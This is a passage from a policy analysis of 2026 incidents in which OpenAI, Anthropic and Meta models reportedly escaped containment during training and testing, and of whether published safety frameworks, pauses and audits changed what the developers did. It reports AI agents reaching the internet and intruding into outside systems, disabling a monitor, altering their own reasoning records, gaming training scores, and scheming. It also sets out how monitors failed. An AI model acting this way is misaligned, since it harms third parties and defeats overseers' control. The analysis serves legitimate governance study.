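OpenAI presents the pause as keeping a promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI wrote that the pause had put into action its commitment to slow or stop development when the risk was unacceptable. But in August it had said it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. These statements can both be true, because OpenAI had promised in general terms to stop if necessary, but its framework gave staff little help in deciding which training to stop or for how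 long.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the company's upgrades since July had proved insufficient. Detection had improved, since OpenAI says its monitor caught the incident, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

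OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. News of the pause was out within a week.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

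Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. Staff fixed the weaknesses, improved the monitoring and shutdown systems, and cut off internet access during training. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out more difficult routes.

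Trying to defeat the new safeguards is a better test than checking that staff have installed them, but OpenAI judged the results itself. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

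OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Withholding a model because of safety test results is roughly how frameworks are meant to work.

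But a model that exceeds its authority is also a problem inside the company. Neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times reports whether employees could use GPT-6.1 after the October restart. According to Inc. Russia, there were reports by mid-November of a delay to GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI had not confirmed any link to the incidents.

### Anthropic's paused tests and training

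Anthropic discovered three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems only when it reviewed old test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It halted external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models from 23 July and disclosed the incidents a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its later assessment. Anthropic reported the fourth incident quickly after finding it, but the incident had happened in January and gone undetected for roughly seven months.

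By 31 August, when Anthropic described its response in full, external evaluations had resumed. Internal ones had stopped only briefly. Before restarting, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and installed a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers of models with reduced safeguards to commit to several practices:

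- keep tests off the internet by default, and check the isolation before each one
- confirm that the task can be solved
- tell the model what is out of bounds
- monitor each run and end it if the model leaves the agreed scope

Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk training environments (sets of scored tasks that a model practises on) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others a better monitor. The company said it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

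The public learned of the training pauses only from this post. In mid-August, when some of its training was probably on hold, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its Risk Report were followed. That statement was consistent with pausing certain environments, which is not the same as pausing a model, but it gave readers a misleading picture of how differently Anthropic and OpenAI were behaving.

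Anthropic restarted before it had finished working out why its models had misbehaved. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time. Two newer models still misbehaved in about 30% of runs.

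A reasonable defence of restarting early is that staff can't study a model's misconduct without running tests, and that Anthropic found its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But another group of its monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake, so a restart condition that relied on them alone would have been unsafe.

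Anthropic already had a stricter restart procedure for faulty training tasks. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its scoring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and given a new certificate before it could enter another training run. Anthropic's published policy has no similar procedure for a model that has misbehaved.

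### Meta, Google and the British tests

Meta has also reported that models escaped their limits during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The same article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic said it would assess the transcripts separately.

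OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, which would include Google. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that statement and names Anthropic and Meta as companies whose systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, but it doesn't describe a Google incident.

### New incidents and responses since October

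In October, OpenAI agents disabled an internal system that monitors misbehaviour (Rao, 2026). These agents are the nearest real counterpart to the agent in the invented case. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models, which partly addresses the danger. If Control Room fails or is attacked, it blocks every request to the models it covers until it is working again, so an agent could not keep itself running simply by disabling it.

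OpenAI has also begun a pilot that gives four outside organisations access to its internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, they are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, and Apollo will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or evading safeguards. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons. Even so, the four organisations may see a misbehaving model before OpenAI decides what to publish.

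The public record of developers' responses is probably far from complete. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it has disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, but the public can't learn from these private warnings what OpenAI restricted afterwards.

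On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training, the first main stage of building its next model, from November to January. This was the most recent response, and no incident prompted it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Amodei called it precautionary. Anthropic first wants better protection for its models' parameters and higher alignment standards. The company alone will judge its progress, and it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

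### The responses compared with the plans

In the table, "in part" means that the plan had a relevant provision but left the decision largely open.

| Response | Plan in force | Was the trigger written down? | Was the restriction? | Were the restart conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model, before July | Preparedness Framework | In part: signs that safeguards are failing call for a review | No | No |
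| OpenAI stops tests and research work, July | Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework | In part: a suspected safety incident | In part: "contain" it | No |
| OpenAI pauses training and holds its largest run, August | Same | In part: a model at the Critical level | Yes, but OpenAI stopped only some development | In part: adequate safeguards, with no published standard |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use, September | Same, plus the August rules | Yes, if the monitor raised a top-priority alert | In part: pause the activity concerned | No |
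| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Same | In part: risks not sufficiently reduced | Yes: withhold release | In part: reduce the risks sufficiently |
| Anthropic pauses tests and training environments, July and August | Responsible Scaling Policy v3.4 | No | No | No |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training, November | Same | No | Optional | No |

OpenAI came closest to following its framework when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had promised not to release a highly capable model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks, and releasing a model that exceeds its authority would be hard to reconcile with that promise. The framework only partly explains the August pause. It required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI also attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach, and the framework did not require a pause in training for that.

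OpenAI improvised in July and published the 30-minute rule in August, after an incident in which such a rule might have helped. By September, staff could rely on the rule to stop the model that had reached the internet, but it didn't cover whether to stop every other frontier model or what to fix first. OpenAI made those decisions without set guidance, and by November it had turned some of them into rules, including the ban on live internet access during frontier training.

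Anthropic, whose policy has no instructions for an incident, also improvised and then wrote rules for its testers. The rules are fairly specific about how to prevent an escape and when to end a test, but they don't cover what should happen to the model afterwards.

Both companies restricted more than their plans clearly required, so the lack of a rule did not stop them from acting once senior staff understood the problem. That lack probably did more harm earlier, when a team at OpenAI had noticed something wrong in May but the company had no effective way to turn that observation into a decision to stop.

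## Do published frameworks change what developers do?

Frameworks have probably changed which safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI put on particular models. There is much less evidence that they change how a developer treats a model that resists control. Several of the largest developers have also loosened their pledges to stop.

A company's decision is good evidence that its framework changed its behavior if the framework required the decision, the decision had a downside for the company, and the company would probably not have made it otherwise. A developer that tests a model for hacking skill before launch may be following its framework, but it might well run the same tests just to learn what the model can do. The last condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the same company without its framework.

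### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards than it had to any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's trials, Opus 4 helped novices with biological weapons tasks significantly more than Google search or earlier models did, Perrigo reports in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

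Anthropic described activating the safeguards as a precaution and said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. But *Activating ASL3 protections* says the policy also applied to any model the company had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. In its full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for the safeguards. On a plain reading, the policy therefore required them. After its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to apply them to the next one whatever the tests showed, because it wanted to get some practice and be ready before the rule applied.

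Anthropic's safeguards include AI classifiers that check prompts and answers as they pass. These use a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 new security controls and had 5.2% of its staff in security and related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it anticipated in its standard. It doesn't say how much of this it would have done anyway.

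A delay would have cost far more, since Claude was bringing in over $2 billion a year. Anthropic told Perrigo that the risk of losing customers to a delay gave it a financial reason to finish its safeguards in time. If that is right, a framework can change what a developer does without delaying a release, and an outsider who looks only for delays will miss the effect.

The best evidence on the third condition comes from a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched on the same day. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold and kept it under the older, lighter safeguards. The same company launched both models and faced the same competitors, so the rating probably explains much of the difference. Still, a company worried about biological weapons might have protected its more dangerous model without a written policy. The second key update to the *International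 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened safeguards on new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out this kind of misuse. All three companies had frameworks, but the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations also gave them reason to add safeguards.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gives his personal view of the policy's record. He considers stronger protection against jailbreaks a partial success and the effect on information security mixed. GovAI notes that after the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 safeguards for models at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

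### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern. In August 2026 it paused internal work that fell short of its new security requirements, because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

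- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra broadly, as it announced in *Safety overview* (2026), but initially reserved the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work.

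The framework clearly required some of this. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, so it had to stop or change any work that lacked them. The framework led less directly to the access limits. It required OpenAI to reduce the risk sufficiently before release, and OpenAI chose restricted access as one way to do so.

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, although that figure also covers models below Critical. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

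It is harder to say what OpenAI would have done without the framework, because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks earlier. OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, and it links the two-week pause in training to the attack. It began monitoring all of Astra's tool use once it decided that the model might be Critical. For models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring only in training and tests. Astra had played no part in the attack, so the rating is the most likely reason for the extra monitoring. But a company under that much public scrutiny might have watched its most capable model more closely anyway.

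OpenAI also decided for itself when it had done enough. It released Astra 27 days after saying that it could not rule out the Critical level. Because OpenAI had not published a standard for that level, outsiders could see that the threshold had started a process but had to trust OpenAI about whether the process had finished.

### What the two cases say about resistance to control

Anthropic designed the ASL-3 safeguards to stop people from misusing Opus 4 or stealing its parameters. A few of these safeguards might also hinder a model that resisted control. Limits on outgoing data, for example, would make it harder for a model to copy itself outside the company. But Anthropic excluded theft by "sophisticated insiders" from the safeguards' scope. These are people who have, or can request, access to systems that process a model's parameters. An AI agent inside the company with that access would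 be more like one of these insiders than like an outside thief.

Before the same launch, Apollo Research tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. A reader quotes this advice in a comment beneath Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) and adds that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final version. Anthropic may have fixed the problem before launch. But version 2.2 of its policy required a written case about misalignment only at the research threshold, so Apollo's advice triggered no requirement. Anthropic had a rule for the risk from weapons and applied expensive safeguards, but it had no rule for this kind of finding about deception, so its response was discretionary.

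Astra's case is more relevant. OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, which could happen during internal development as well as after release. It added a monitor to the released model to stop work that appears unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but the task ends for developers who connect to the model through their own software.

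OpenAI also reported better behaviour. In a simulation based on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed and ran the simulation itself. Within weeks, it also shelved Astra's successor because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

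These measures followed from Astra's skill at hacking. A model just as willing to evade its limits but poor at finding software flaws would not have crossed the threshold, and the framework would not have required them. The case is decent evidence that a threshold can make a developer protect itself from its own model, but only when the model is also dangerous in a way the developer already measures.

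### The weakened pledges

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached red lines. Some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined frameworks across the industry.

The evidence differs between the four companies. Anthropic and Meta dropped their general promises to stop, and Google narrowed its conditions for continuing development. The finding is least clear for OpenAI, whose framework still requires a halt at the Critical level. The institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but its main recommendations to OpenAI concern other matters, such as company leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Axios points out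 that several prominent members of the panel already had significant concerns about advanced AI, which is a reason to check the finding against the published texts. Those texts support it well for Anthropic and Meta.

A pledge does little to restrain a company that drops it once it becomes burdensome. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise its key commitments, and had said so, but that it was easy to get the impression the company had bound itself. But a company that felt free to ignore its framework would have little reason to rewrite it and face the criticism. The rewrites therefore suggest that developers expect a published promise to constrain them, at least by making a breach embarrassing.

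A weaker pledge didn't always mean less cautious conduct, either. Within two months of the finding, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that they paused training after their models broke limits. Those pauses are better evidence of how a company responds to a serious incident than of how its framework affects its decisions.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied an earlier set of promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and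 the whole team then settled the rest.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| The other ten | 40.7% |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for adversarial testing that covered every risk named in the commitments, including the control of autonomous systems.

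The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and even if the other five had all scored that high, the average would have been only 20.8%.

Bengio and colleagues cite the study as evidence that companies have kept voluntary commitments inconsistently. That is fair, with some qualifications. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and companies have good reasons to say little about security. Some high scores are also misleading, because a company that makes no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling them. The commitments were a short, vague document that the government had negotiated, whereas a developer writes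 its own framework and can make it as specific as it likes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that adherence to voluntary commitments probably varies between companies and types of risk.

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed what a company does. The first companies to sign scored higher, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, OpenAI could have scored 83.3% without changing much. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment within about six months, partly to show what they changed.

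### Why cause is so hard to establish

The same difficulty affects frameworks. An ideal study would compare similar developers with and without a framework, but no such comparison group exists. The developers with frameworks include the richest and most closely watched in the industry. Mistral, which has none, also differs from them in size and business model. It releases its models' parameters for anyone to download and told Axios that its customers can build in their own safety controls. Any difference in conduct between Mistral and Anthropic could have many causes. Comparing one company before and after it adopted a framework doesn't solve the problem, because its models, its competitors and now the law have changed over the same period.

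A developer may also fill its framework with measures it already takes or would soon have taken. Anthropic says many of its ASL-3 security measures follow the best practices of other security-conscious organisations. A company with fast-growing revenue and more secrets to protect would probably have adopted some of them without a framework.

The evidence is also limited. Developers mostly judge their own compliance, and Perrigo points out that when Anthropic released Opus 4, there was no outside penalty for breaking its policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the shortage of outside checks partly to how new most frameworks are, and notes that there are no standardised external audits. According to Gioino, Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that the tests companies publish "maybe have not been representative" of where they had actually used a model.

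A developer can change a rule just before the rule applies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch of Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by insiders with access to the systems that process a model's parameters. Anthropic considered the change minor, while critics accused it of weakening the standard at the last minute. Anthropic says it met the revised standard at launch, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the earlier one.

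Lovely found that Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The main version history did not mention the change, though a marked-up copy of the policy on the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that the current one did set ability thresholds for ASL-4, and that it had a defined process for revisions. The current policy lacked detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds. This seems a smaller retreat than the change to the security standard, but it shows how closely people have to read the policy to notice such changes.

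*Silent Revision* (2026) compares every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks with what each developer said about its revisions, to measure how many of the material changes those statements disclosed. It also examines whether commitments tend to get stronger or weaker.

A company could obey every rule in force on launch day and still be unconstrained if it had changed the rules the week before. A fairer test would hold a developer to the version of its framework in force when it started training the model. Anthropic, for example, would then have to explain any difference between that version and what it did.

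### What an independent audit could add

Auditors with access to a developer's internal records could answer questions that can't be answered from its press releases. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety claims and assess their practices. The auditors would see how a company trains its models and allocates computing power, read its governance records and interview staff. They would also examine models used only inside the company, and would return after major changes or serious incidents. The public would get a summary, while the board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report.

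Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | What an audit could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more access and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
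| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, taking less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Many contributors belong to organisations that already do this kind of work, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more demand for it. But their argument doesn't depend on that. Financial auditors routinely read confidential records and publish conclusions that investors rely on.

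Dated records, such as minutes and drafts, would be the most useful evidence of whether a framework caused a decision. They could show whether Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 because the company was about to miss it, and whether anyone at OpenAI proposed lighter controls for Astra and lost the argument because of the framework. In the invented case, an auditor could find out whether the chief executive asked for the agents back by Friday, who refused, and which rule that person cited. These records would not prove what the company would have done without a framework, but they would be much stronger evidence than its own account of its motives.

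Developers have so far tried narrower checks. Before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had outside auditors examine its initial design for the security controls, and they suggested important improvements. Those audits did not cover whether the decision to release a model followed the policy. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and, with Redwood Research, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could make such checks routine.

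Auditing a model that resists control is also difficult because the model may have tampered with the evidence. Gioino reports that Sam Manning of GovAI said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their own reasoning. His colleague Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". An auditor who arrived afterwards could face the same three-hour gap as the engineer, unless the company had kept logs that its agents couldn't edit.
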